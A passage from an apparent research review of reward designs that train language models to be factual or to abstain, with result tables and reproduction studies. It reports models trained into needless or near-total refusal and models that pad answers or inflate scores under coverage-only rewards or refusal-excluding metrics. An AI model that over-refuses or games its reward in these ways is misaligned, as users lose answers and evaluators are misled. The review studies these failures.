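When only truthfulness was rewarded, precision on LongWiki rose to 0.724 but recall fell by almost half. This reward is graded, so graded rewards can cause a loss of content too, as response-level rewards can. When only the checklist was rewarded, recall rose and precision fell slightly. The mixed reward improved all four measures.

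A simpler reward came close to this result. In runs that started from a version of the model already trained to reason, a FActScore reward gave a LongFact recall of 0.406. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised recall to 0.652, with a precision of 0.757. The full checklist method reached a recall of 0.668 and a precision of 0.783, so its advantage is modest on measures that count claims.

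A judge preferred the mixed-reward model's LongFact answers to those of the untrained model 94.6 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because responses grew from about 100 to 700 tokens during training and the judge's instructions favoured comprehensive answers. The method also improved recall and precision on a standard instruction-tuned model, in a run that replaced the general quality term with a KL penalty.

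### Correcting a reward for coverage alone

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite problem: many developers already train models on checklists, and rewarding coverage alone encourages long, careless answers. In one sample about allergic coughs, the model finished its answer, signed off and then began again several times.

Their reward, FORK, combines checklist recall R with a precision score P. A grader splits the answer into sentences, and P is the share of sentences that are both factually correct and necessary. Each checklist point has one unit of credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence is necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets for the answer. Unlike plain factual precision, P therefore falls when an answer is padded with true but unnecessary sentences.

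The reward is a weighted harmonic mean:

(1 + b²) × P × R / (b² × P + R)

Here b sets the weight on recall. (Ryu and colleagues call it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) With b = 1, the formula gives the ordinary harmonic mean. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the final judge:

| Model | Checklist recall | Precision | Length relative to start | Preferred to starting model |
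|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| FORK, b = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

FORK kept about three quarters of the recall gain and reversed the loss of precision. On HealthBench, an external medical test, the judge preferred its answers 74.1 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent for coverage alone. The higher starting figures in the abstract, 10.6 and 22.1 percent, come from a variant that adds new checklist items during training.

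Despite the gain in precision, the model did not become more accurate than it was at the start. On a separate scale from 1 to 7, factual correctness fell from 4.90 to 3.77 with coverage alone. FORK prevented most of this drop, with a score of 4.81. The higher precision score must therefore mainly reflect a larger share of necessary sentences.

Ryu and colleagues also compared the harmonic mean of precision and recall with their simple average, which is relevant to whether a reward should multiply or add the two. An answer with perfect precision and a recall of 0.2 has the same average as an answer with 0.6 on both, but its harmonic mean is only 0.33. Accordingly, the model trained on the average was more precise than the one trained on the harmonic mean, at 55.3 percent, but its recall reached only 26.2 percent. The harmonic mean, like a product, is zero if either part is zero. But because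 precision is graded, one bad sentence in a long answer lowers the reward slightly instead of removing all credit for coverage.

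## Training experiments on abstention

On a short question, a model can be cautious only by abstaining. An abstention is useful if it replaces a wrong answer and needless if it replaces a right one. Few experiments report this question by question, but their totals can be used to estimate how many wrong answers were avoided for each right answer lost. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good ("even stakes"), abstaining is worthwhile when it avoids more than one wrong answer per right answer lost. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, abstaining breaks even when it avoids one wrong answer for every three right answers lost. The estimates are net figures, because training can also turn wrong answers into right ones.

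### Binary RAR on short questions

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested their models on PopQA, which has short questions about famous and obscure subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The number of right answers and the abstention rate before training are calculated from the published figures.

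| | PopQA, before → after | GPQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 71.2% → 26.8% | 50.0% → 28.3% |
| Abstained | 8.4% → 55.2% | 1.2% → 27.5% |
| Right | 20.4% → 18.0% | 48.8% → 44.2% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 22.3% → 40.2% | 49.4% → 60.9% |
| Accuracy when forced to answer | 20.2% → 20.6% | 48.2% → 48.8% |

On PopQA, the model lost 2.4 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 44.4 wrong ones, or about 18 wrong answers avoided for each right answer lost. On GPQA, it lost 4.6 and avoided 21.7, or about five for each. If the model had chosen the additional abstentions at random, it would have lost about 10 right answers on PopQA and 13 on GPQA.

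The last row comes from a separate test in which the model had to give its best guess. Accuracy didn't fall, so training had not made the model less able to answer. The test also gives a rough measure of how often the model abstained when it would have been right. On PopQA, the trained model is right on 20.6 percent of questions when forced to answer and 18.0 percent when free to abstain, so it would have been right in about 5 percent of the cases where it abstained. On GPQA the figure is about 17 percent. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time, and the answers the model withheld were mostly no better than guesses.

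If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, the model still abstains too little on PopQA. It is wrong on most of the questions it attempts, so it would score higher by abstaining on every question. In theory, Binary RAR with a weak KL penalty leads to almost constant abstention, so training evidently stopped long before that point.

The 2025 abstract reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers", but these figures are percentage points. The relative reductions are 62 and 43 percent. The 2026 abstract gives a relative reduction of 54.4 percent, which matches the average of the two benchmarks in the earlier version.

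Training on plain precision also reduced wrong answers, but by less:

| Wrong answers | PopQA, 8B | GPQA, 8B | PopQA, 4B | GPQA, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 71.2% | 50.0% | 82.2% | 55.1% |
| Plain precision | 43.6% | 41.1% | 73.0% | 51.3% |
| Binary RAR | 26.8% | 28.3% | 46.6% | 37.3% |

When forced to answer, the precision-trained 8B model was right on 19.6 percent of PopQA questions and 47.7 percent of GPQA questions, close to its accuracy before training. Most of its improvement must therefore also come from abstaining, on at least about 37 percent of PopQA questions.

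For the 8B model, the two rewards differed by only 3.1 points on long answers but by 14.7 points on the average of these two benchmarks. Partial credit can't directly explain the larger gap, because a short answer usually makes one claim, so plain precision also gives it either 1 or 0. The remaining possible explanations are the score for an answer without claims, the stricter definition of failure, the shorter training run, and habits the model picked up from longer answers.

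The 4B model has less knowledge than the 8B model but abstained less often on PopQA after Binary RAR training, on between 37 and 53 percent of questions. This may be because its KL penalty was three times as strong.

### A separate score for abstaining

Binary RAR gives the same reward for a right answer and an abstention, while the ternary reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In their TruthRL experiments, Wei and colleagues compared the ternary reward with a correctness-only reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The correctness-only reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which is equivalent to 1 and 0 under GRPO. Each cell shows the average percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

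| | Start | Correctness-only | Ternary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with retrieved documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Llama, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen, with retrieved documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

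The correctness-only reward produced the most right answers in every row, but it almost eliminated abstention, and in three of the four rows the model gave more wrong answers than at the start. The ternary reward avoided between 3.4 and 7.5 wrong answers for each right answer lost relative to the correctness-only reward.

The best-known result, for Llama with documents on CRAG alone, is better still, with wrong answers falling from 43.5 to 19.4 percent and right answers rising from 48.8 to 56.6 percent. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5 percent of the time, while the correctness-only model got nearly all of them wrong.

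Needless abstention was most apparent outside the training domain. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, a supervised method that trains a model to say "I don't know" on questions it had gotten wrong. The starting Llama model answered 83.0 percent of grade-school math problems correctly, but after R-Tuning it abstained on 91.3 percent of them. The model trained on the ternary reward abstained on 2.7 percent and answered 84.6 percent correctly.

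They also varied the score for abstaining, using Llama with documents on CRAG:

| Score for abstaining | Answer if p exceeds | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the score for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and 1.1 right ones. Raising it again to +0.5 removed only 3.6 more wrong answers but 6.1 more right ones, so about 63 percent of the extra abstentions replaced right answers. That is roughly what the threshold predicts, since the model should now withhold answers with a 50 to 75 percent chance of being right. These abstentions are unnecessary if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but they are correct in a use that requires 75 percent confidence.

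Wei and colleagues conclude that a score of 0 for abstaining is best. However, they judge the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same formula as the reward they prefer. If the metric also gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher than the one trained with 0, 51.6 to 49.2.

### How GRPO reinforces abstention

The ternary reward has its strongest effect in groups that contain no right answer. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question that it can't answer:

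1. Six attempts are wrong and two are abstentions.
2. Under a correctness-only reward, all eight get the same score. Every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.
3. Under the ternary reward, the wrong answers score −1 and the abstentions 0. The mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43.
4. Each abstention gets an advantage of (0 + 0.75)/0.43, or +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58.
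5. The update makes abstaining more likely, so the next group for this question will probably contain more abstentions. The push continues until all eight attempts are abstentions. The scores are then equal again and learning stops.

In a group with some right answers, an abstention has a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber right ones, because it scores 0 and the group's mean is negative. With one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the advantages are +2.12 for the right answer, −0.71 for each wrong one and +0.71 for each abstention, so abstaining still becomes more likely. With four right, two wrong and two abstentions, they are +0.90, −1.51 and −0.30, so abstaining becomes less likely. Wei and colleagues say that any group with an abstention and at least one right answer discourages abstention. This isn't true of the first example, although they did observe that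 abstention in such groups declined over training.

In GRPO, the size of the abstention score has no effect in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions. Whether an abstention scores −0.9, 0 or +0.5, the group has only two different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation turns them into +1.73 and −0.58 every time. A developer's choice of abstention score may therefore make no difference on the hardest questions.

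### Collapse into constant abstention

*KARL* trained the same two starting models on 19,200 questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, using the fixed ternary reward. Accuracy dropped early in training at every batch size tested. At the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question and could no longer learn. Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common of those that affect abstention, so the early updates mostly pushed the model towards abstaining.

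The starting Llama model was right on 38.7 percent of these questions and wrong on 55.3 percent, so answering everything would have lost points. This is the main condition for collapse in Che and colleagues' theory. It can't be sufficient for collapse, because Wei and colleagues' models also started with more wrong answers than right ones when answering from memory, and they kept answering about a third to a half of the questions.

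The remedy has two parts. The first is a reward that depends on whether any attempt in the group is right. If at least one is, right answers score +1 and both wrong answers and abstentions score −1. If none is, abstentions score +1 and wrong answers score −1. The second part is a two-stage schedule. In the first stage, half of the questions use a correctness-only reward, which gives no signal in groups without a right answer. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward. The results below are for Llama on NaturalQuestions.

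| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Correctness-only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed ternary | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| New reward throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| First stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Both stages, but the first entirely correctness-only | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% |

The new reward did little by itself. In groups without a right answer, it produces the same advantages as the fixed ternary reward because there are only two different scores. Most of the gain in right answers came from mixing in the correctness-only reward, but too much of that reward is harmful. In the last row, the model had stopped abstaining after a first stage without any incentive to abstain, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

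Compared with the fixed ternary reward, the full method abstained on 13.0 fewer questions per 100 and answered 7.8 more correctly. On the biomedical questions in BioASQ, it abstained on 24.2 fewer per 100 and answered 18.7 more correctly. Much of the abstention under the fixed reward was therefore unnecessary at even stakes. On the BBH reasoning benchmark, the fixed reward raised Llama's abstention rate from 2.1 to 28.1 percent and lowered its accuracy by 10.9 points, whereas the full method lowered it by 1.8 points.

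Qwen's results on NaturalQuestions are a counterexample. With the fixed ternary reward, the model answered 11.9 percent of questions correctly and 5.1 percent incorrectly, compared with 26.3 and 24.2 percent with the full method. At even stakes, where a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, the fixed reward scores higher, 6.8 to 2.1. The reliability measure in *KARL* favors the full method, 51.3 to 26.0, partly because it gives zero to a model that never answers. In the other seven combinations of model and benchmark, the full method scores higher at even stakes, and in six of them it also has the higher reliability score.

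### Varying the reward for abstaining

In their experiment with medical questions, Jha and colleagues trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B for up to 500 steps with each of four abstention scores. Right answers always scored +1 and wrong ones −1. Each cell again shows right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Score for abstaining | Answer if p exceeds | Granite | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with an "I don't know" option | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
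| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Both models abstain more often as the score for abstaining rises, but at very different rates. Granite's abstention rate rises from 7 to 78 percent when the score moves from −0.25 to 0. Granite starts out right about half the time, so small changes to a threshold near one half affect many questions. Qwen3 is right more often, and its abstention rate changes gradually.

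Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. Qwen3's results at +0.3 offer limited support. Compared with the starting model, it lost 17.4 right answers to avoid 17.0 wrong ones, so about half of the extra abstentions were needless if a wrong answer is as bad as a right answer is good. Some of that loss came from the training itself, since right answers also fell at −0.5, where the model never abstained. The test set had only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a standard error of up to 5 points.

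The method failed to teach abstention on open-ended mathematics problems. With the abstention score set at −0.25, Granite's accuracy rose from 46 to 66 percent, but its abstention rate fell from 0.03 percent to zero. Jha and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration. At the initial rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention that the algorithm could reinforce. On the medical questions, where "I don't know" was a listed option, about 42 percent of groups would contain one at the start of training.

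They then added supervised training before the reinforcement learning to teach the model to abstain. In one version, they replaced a random 30 percent of the medical training answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention score of −0.5, the model was right on 35 percent of the mathematics problems, wrong on 26 percent and abstained on 39 percent. Compared with the starting model, it avoided 28 wrong answers per 100 problems and lost 11 right ones. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it avoided only 8 wrong answers per 100 problems and lost 31 right ones, so it abstained mostly on problems that it could have learned to solve.

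Choosing the "I don't know" labels based on the model's errors gave worse results on mathematics, although it should have worked better. The model answered 21.3 percent of questions correctly and 33.7 percent incorrectly. Jha and colleagues attribute the worse results to the supervised stage, after which the model abstained about 60 percent of the time and never recovered.

### Rewards that follow the difficulty of the question

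A fixed abstention score is the same for a question the model usually gets right as for one it always gets wrong. *TIAR* instead ties the incentive to abstain to the model's current success rate. Putting this adjustment into the reward raises the group's mean on hard questions, which weakens the reinforcement of the rare right answer. In a trial, this lowered average accuracy by 0.76 points. *TIAR* therefore adds the adjustment to the abstentions' advantages after GRPO has computed them.

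The method's gain over the fixed ternary reward was small. With Llama, it did better on 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, a benchmark that includes questions with false premises or no known answer. The benchmark's measure, abstention F1, combines the share of abstentions that were warranted with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Doing better on 17 of 31 is close to what chance would produce, and the results come from a single training run. Training with the fixed reward did not collapse here despite a batch size of 64, but it lasted only 20 steps.

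The effect is larger in search agents, models that look up information in several steps before they answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When training started from the ordinary model, a score of only 0.05 for abstaining led it to refuse 99.9 percent of the questions. To maximize its expected score, the model should refuse only when its chance of being right is below 5 percent. Training can make it refuse more often than that because an untrained agent often fails, refusing takes less work than searching, and GRPO gives the same advantages for a score of 0.05 as for 0.5 in groups without a right answer.

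Their alternative first measures how often a model trained without abstention answers each question correctly. If that success rate is p, abstaining earns 1 − p^γ, where the "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A second term changes the score if the model abstains more or less often than expected across a batch. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.13 on a question the model gets right half the time. Before the batch correction, the model should answer if p exceeds about 0.25.

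The table compares this with a fixed score, using a model that had first been trained on 5,000 search sessions written by a stronger model. The figures for wrong answers were calculated by subtracting right answers and refusals from the total.

| Abstention score | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Set per question, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

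Both methods avoided about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions, but training with the fixed score lost 6.4 right answers, while training with the per-question score lost only 2.3. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that tying the reward to difficulty reduces needless abstention. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model may refuse more often on questions about minority cultures and topics covered mainly in less common languages, because it tends to know less about them.

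### Letting the user set the risk

All of these rewards fix how abstaining is scored during training. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* lets the user set a confidence threshold t instead. The first method stated t in the prompt, but the model failed to respond to it, so the second method trained the model to state a confidence c with each answer. The system shows the answer if c is at least t and withholds it otherwise.

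The reward is an average over all possible thresholds. At a threshold t, the system scores +1 for showing a right answer, −1 for showing a wrong one, and 2t − 1 for withholding its answer. If t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an answer with stated confidence c scores an average of 2c − c² if it is right and −c² if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. Like the Brier score, this reward is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right, p. The average is then p², so the model can also increase its reward by becoming more accurate, and a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0.

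The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means the confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. The gain measures how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when the system withholds answers. It is the logarithm of that improvement, averaged over thresholds.

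| Whole answers | Right if it always answers | Ranking score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.084 |
| Correctness-only reward | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.101 |
| Confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.802 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.207 |

With natural logarithms, a gain of 0.802 means the ratio more than doubled. Training didn't reduce accuracy, so the model lost no right answers unless the user asked for caution. At a threshold of one half, the model made the right choice between answering and abstaining on 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 60.5 percent for always abstaining.

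The skill carried over only partly to facts. On SimpleQA, the trained model's ranking score rose from 0.561 to 0.704, even though it knew the answers to only 5.8 percent of the questions. The researchers describe calibration as a transferable skill that doesn't depend on knowledge. But at a threshold of one half, the model made the right choice on only 54.0 percent of the questions. Needless abstentions can account for at most 5.8 points of the remaining 46, so the model must have given confident wrong answers to at least 40 percent of the questions. Almost all of its abstentions were useful, but it should have abstained far more often.

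The same method can mark single claims. The model writes a full solution and attaches a confidence to each step, and the system highlights the steps below the user's threshold. It doesn't delete them, because later steps in a proof depend on earlier ones. The training data say only whether the final answer is right, so the researchers combine the steps' confidences into one number and apply the same reward. They tried two ways of combining them:

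- **The product** treats the steps as independent. Ten steps at 0.8 each give 0.11, which may be a fair estimate for a wrong solution even though each step's confidence is too high.
- **The minimum** uses only the least certain step. To reach 0.11, the model has to give that confidence to at least one particular step, which encourages it to identify the weakest one.

GPT-5 then judged each step:

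| Single claims | Claims that are right | Ranking score | Gain | Right choice at a threshold of one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.8% | 0.617 | 0.027 | 56.3% |
| Product | 49.7% | 0.741 | 0.183 | 52.6% |
| Minimum | 53.7% | 0.788 | 0.301 | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 0.719 | 0.019 | 89.1% |

The minimum version worked better than the product version for single claims, and both ranked claims better than the starting model did. Their flags were still often wrong. The minimum version would have made the right choice on 53.7 percent of claims without any flags, and flagging added about 8 points. Flagging added 3 points for the product version and none for Gemini.

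These results show that a model can learn something about which of its claims are doubtful from an all-or-nothing verdict on its final answer, without a check on each claim. Flagging also avoids the main drawback of omission, because a needlessly flagged claim stays in the answer, where the reader can still use it. But the evidence comes from mathematics, where one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. A biography has no final answer to grade, and the study's only test on facts used whole answers. A response-level fact-check like Binary RAR could provide a verdict on a biography, but nobody has yet trained a model to flag a biography's claims this way.

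## Independent re-runs and the reliability of the scores

The graded reward with a relevance term and Binary RAR both did well in experiments by the groups that designed them. Two other groups have since trained models with one or both rewards and found much smaller effects.

### A second comparison of the two rewards

*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, uses both rewards as baselines for its own method. Its graded baseline adds a detail term and a relevance term to plain precision. This makes it close to the full reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which the Binary RAR experiments left out. The researchers trained five models and scored them on five benchmarks of long answers. Their main measure, F1@K, combines precision with a capped count of supported claims, here called helpfulness. Each cell in the table gives average scores across the benchmarks for the starting model, the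 graded reward and Binary RAR.

| Model | F1@K | Precision | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 / 59.93 / 59.73 | 55.09 / 55.51 / 54.92 | 74.97 / 73.41 / 73.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 / 65.16 / 65.76 | 60.24 / 60.30 / 62.68 | 79.44 / 78.04 / 76.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 / 69.15 / 68.48 | 62.72 / 64.94 / 63.84 | 79.89 / 81.08 / 80.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.78 / 59.47 / 60.08 | 56.39 / 54.43 / 54.59 | 63.23 / 73.47 / 74.82 |
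| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 / 67.95 / 68.10 | 62.90 / 63.02 / 62.61 | 67.70 / 80.61 / 81.02 |

The F1 scores for the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points. Binary RAR scores higher on three models and lower on two, with an average lead of 0.1 points. Its largest advantage in precision, 2.4 points on Qwen3-8B, comes almost entirely from Factory-Hard, where it is 10.7 points ahead in precision but 11.2 points behind in helpfulness.

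In the re-run, neither reward improved the Qwen models much. Binary RAR had originally cut the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 76 to 46 percent. The re-run found no such improvement, with the model's precision on biographies falling from 30.7 to 29.6 percent.

The Llama models improved a great deal, but entirely by making more supported claims, not by becoming more precise. This is odd for Binary RAR, which gives no credit for extra claims and in theory encourages short answers. Helpfulness rose by about the same amount under both rewards, so a shared cause seems more likely than either reward formula. One candidate is the supervised stage in which the researchers taught the Llama models to reason before answering. If the starting scores were measured before that stage, it accounts for part of the gain.

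The training budget is the main reason for caution about the weak results. The researchers trained their own method on 5,000 prompts from ELI5, a set of Reddit questions, and used another 3,000 for a second stage, on eight H100 chips. The appendix gives the formulas for the two baselines but omits the number of steps and prompts, the KL coefficient, and the weights for the detail and relevance terms. The original Binary RAR runs used about 32,000 prompts, and their results depended heavily on the KL coefficient. A baseline with less training or an untuned coefficient could easily perform worse than the reward allows. The comparison is better evidence that the two rewards perform similarly under the same conditions than that neither works.

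### Training on labelled reasoning

The method that *Only Say What You Know* proposes doesn't use a reward in its main stage. It teaches the model to mark which of its own reasoning steps it can rely on:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step. A step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, and the best results came with a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5.
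3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that its facts come only from reliable steps.
4. The model trains on the labelled reasoning followed by the rewritten answer.

Before any training, rewriting raised the precision of 1,000 sampled answers from 67.8 to 79.8 percent. With this training, Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 69.11. Its precision rose from 60.2 to 70.8 percent, but its helpfulness fell from 79.4 to 73.1. A second stage, in which a larger model corrects a smaller one's output, recovered some of the helpfulness and raised the F1 to 70.63. The Qwen models' answers became 56 to 63 percent shorter.

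Most of the benefit seems to come from the rewritten answers. In Qwen3-14B, the full method raised the average F1 from 67.5 to 73.1. Training on rewritten answers without the reliability labels gave 69.7, while training on the original answers with the labels gave 68.0. The comparison with the two rewards is somewhat biased towards the new method, because VeriScore produced that method's training labels and also measured the result.

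The paper's other baseline, abstaining from whole answers, did far worse than any other method. It lowered Qwen3-8B's F1 from 65.6 to 30.2 and Llama-3.2-3B's from 55.8 to 7.9. Precision also fell by about half on Qwen3-8B. That would be strange if the model had declined only its worst answers, and it suggests that the average counts a refusal as zero. Still, helpfulness fell from 79.4 to 32.1, so the model did provide less useful content.

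### Five methods in their original settings

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods for training models to be factual. Binary RAR was not among them. Two of the methods, FLAME and FactAlign, date from 2024 and learn from fixed collections of better and worse answers. FLAME ranks answers by precision. FactAlign labels an answer good if its F1 exceeds the model's own average, and it also labels each sentence. A third, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, is the graded reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

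The remaining two methods were designed for short questions. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards a reasoning model for its final answer and for the share of facts in its reasoning that a knowledge base supports. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples six answers to each question to estimate whether the model knows the answer and how consistently it answers. It adds these estimates to the prompt and trains the model with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

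None of the five reproduced in full:

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Biography precision, lead over standard training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME | Win rate against standard training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | F1@100, retrained small model | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions, released model | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
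| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FactGRPO | Supported claims per biography | 10.3 → 14.8 | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| FAITH | Precision on known questions, without retrieval | +1.20 points | +0.33 points |

Several of these failures have ordinary explanations. Amatya and colleagues retrained FactAlign without the general-purpose data used in the original training mix, and the original paper had also found a small loss when that data was left out. FactAlign's released model did beat its starting model by 2.7 points, with 19 percent fewer unsupported claims. FLAME's developers never released their reward models, so Amatya and colleagues had to substitute others.

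The FactGRPO re-run matters most for graded rewards, but it was small. It lasted 400 steps, about a tenth of the published optimisation, and trained only a rank-32 adapter, a small set of added parameters, whereas the original updated the whole model. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, so the run can't show what the reward does once training succeeds. Amatya and colleagues accept that the run tests a tenth of the budget and not the method.

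FAITH's results may have more to do with its formula, which in effect rewards only correctness. A correct answer earns 1, and every answer also gets +2, +1, −1 or −2 depending on the model's estimated knowledge of the question. As Dong and colleagues write it, this second term is the same for every answer to a given question, so a refusal scores no higher than a wrong answer. The reproduced model practically never refused, even though the method classified between 17 and 56 percent of the questions as unknown. Its supervised stage also trained it only on answers. Most of FAITH's published gain comes from a final step that looks up Wikipedia passages and corrects the answer. The average gain was 10 points with that step and 1.2 without it.

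### How KnowRL's score rose through refusals

KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below two thirds. The full reward adds a format term and the share of supported facts. Ren and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with different parts of this reward and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA. The column of right answers is calculated from the other two.

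| Reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
| Format only | 2.0% | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Format and supported facts | 2.0% | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Format and correctness | 2.0% | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| All three | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| All three, but −1 for a refusal | 1.0% | 78.7% | 20.3% |

The paper's main result is a drop in wrong answers from 78.0 to 57.7 percent, and refusals account for all of it. The graded term for supported facts did not reduce wrong answers by itself, and the full reward stopped reducing them once each refusal lost the model a point. The benefit therefore comes from the credit for abstaining, not from partial credit for true facts. This benefit is real on questions this hard, where nearly every attempt is wrong.

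In the reproduction, the same incentive often led to many more refusals. Four of the runs by Amatya and colleagues ended with the model refusing 97 to 100 percent of the time. In one of them, the refusal rate rose from 0.9 percent in the first fifth of training to 85 percent in the third fifth and 98 percent in the last. Two of the four runs used the settings in the released code, where the learning rate is ten times the paper's. The other two used the paper's settings but skipped its supervised first stage.

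A fifth run, with that supervised first stage and the lower learning rate, kept refusals at about 0.2 percent. The first stage had cut refusals from 22.7 to 3.7 percent on a test set, so the algorithm had fewer of them to reinforce, and the lower rate made each update smaller. Neither change removes the incentive to refuse, and the run may have ended, after 150 steps, before the model learned to refuse more often. The researchers also fixed a bug that had halved the number of facts extracted from the reasoning, but this didn't prevent the collapse.

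KnowRL's released model also refuses most questions, which its accuracy score does not show. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the starting model refused 10.2 percent and answered 9 of the other 449 correctly, an accuracy of 2.00 percent. The released model refused 93.0 percent and answered 2 of the remaining 35 correctly, an accuracy of 5.71 percent. Accuracy almost tripled, despite fewer correct answers, because the metric excludes refusals. With only 35 attempts, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so the apparent gain could also be chance.

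### The common benchmark

To compare the methods fairly, Amatya and colleagues then used each of the five to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with that method's own data and a rank-32 adapter. They tested the models on two sets of short questions and two sets of prompts that call for long answers. Alpaca-Fact is a set of fact-seeking requests from ordinary chatbot use.

| | SimpleQA, right / wrong / abstained | TruthfulQA, right | Biographies, supported claims | Biographies, precision | Alpaca-Fact, precision |
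|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.4 / 15.4 / 81.2 | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 11.7 / 85.1 | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2 / 15.5 / 81.3 | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 14.6 / 82.2 | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% | 58.2% |
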